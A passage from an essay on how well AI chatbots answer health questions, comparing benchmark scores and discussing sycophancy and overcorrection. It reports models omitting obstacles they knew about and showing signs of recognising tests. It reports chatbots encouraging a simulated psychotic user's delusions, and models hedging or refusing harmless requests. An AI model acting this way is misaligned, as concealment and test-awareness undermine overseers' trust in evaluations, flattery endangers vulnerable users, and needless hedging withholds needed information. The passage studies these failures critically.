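The newest models do better on health questions than the ones in most of the audits. OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional of 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A newer version can also score lower than the one before it. A comparison by the software company Vellum gives 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but 56.6 for its successor, Fable 5.1.

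Small differences between such scores mean little. Vellum's figure of 63.4 for Astra dates from before OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it had run the test. On HealthBench Hard, a harder set of questions, OpenAI reports an adjusted score of 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports 41.2 using the same adjustment. The two teams may have used different settings or a different model as the judge. OpenAI also thinks leading models are approaching the point where noise limits what the original HealthBench can measure, and recommends the Professional version, which is about clinicians' needs and so is further from the son's question.

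Factual accuracy also seems to be improving. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI said in June 2026 that the rate of health answers flagged for factual problems in live use had fallen by 71 per cent in two months. That could mean many fewer errors or only a few, depending on the starting rate. OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error. On these, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported error.

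That last test contains only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong, so it excludes any falsehood convincing enough to fool everyone. A model could steadily improve on the test while still making just as many errors that users don't notice.

Other tests check whether models hide bad news. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that needs web search but disables the search tool, much as Williams and colleagues disabled their chatbot's booking tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. This improvement may not last. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that its November models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz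 argues that unchanged scores therefore represent a decline, because the tests become less trustworthy.

Agreement with vulnerable users still varies between companies. In an experiment described in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model did not. OpenAI also simulates distressed users, and its October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, lists a further test called MentalHealthBench.

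A test built around a user's false belief would miss the warning about the biopsy, because the son never suggested it. A test of whether a chatbot reports its own failures would miss it too. HealthBench could catch it if the question was about a biopsy and a doctor had written a criterion that the warning violated. But an invented danger that no doctor anticipated might not lower the answer's score. None of these tests measures how vivid or moving an answer is, so none can show whether the remaining errors are emotionally gripping.

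### Correcting too far

A chatbot that resists approval too strongly can also become less useful, most obviously because it may needlessly disagree with users, who are often right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users hold a true belief and 100 a false one. A detector that flags 80 per cent of the false beliefs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones will flag 80 users who are wrong and 45 who are right. More than a third of the users the penalty trains the model to contradict would therefore be right. Similarly, the models that Chen and colleagues trained to reject illogical drug requests also turned down some reasonable ones.

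A cold tone may also drive users away, even though fine-tuning for one did not generally harm accuracy in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025 after users found it too formal. If a company ignores such complaints, it may lose frightened users to a warmer, less accurate chatbot, but if it acts on them, it is training on approval again. The hindsight experiment is somewhat encouraging, since its honest chatbot was at first nearly as popular as the misleading one.

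Changes meant to make a model kinder or safer can also affect its factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update meant to improve answers in sensitive conversations. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 per cent. Differences this small may be chance, but they are a reason to repeat factual tests after changing how a model talks to users.

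Hedging is probably the most likely form of overcorrection in health, because a cautious answer looks responsible. If the son asks about the cleanse and the chatbot replies that every patient is different and he should consult a professional, the reply is accurate but leaves out the one thing he needed to know, and he may take the omission as permission. That reply would earn at most 7 of the 25 points on the invented rubric above. Developers can reduce such evasions somewhat without accepting more dangerous answers. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add too many caveats.
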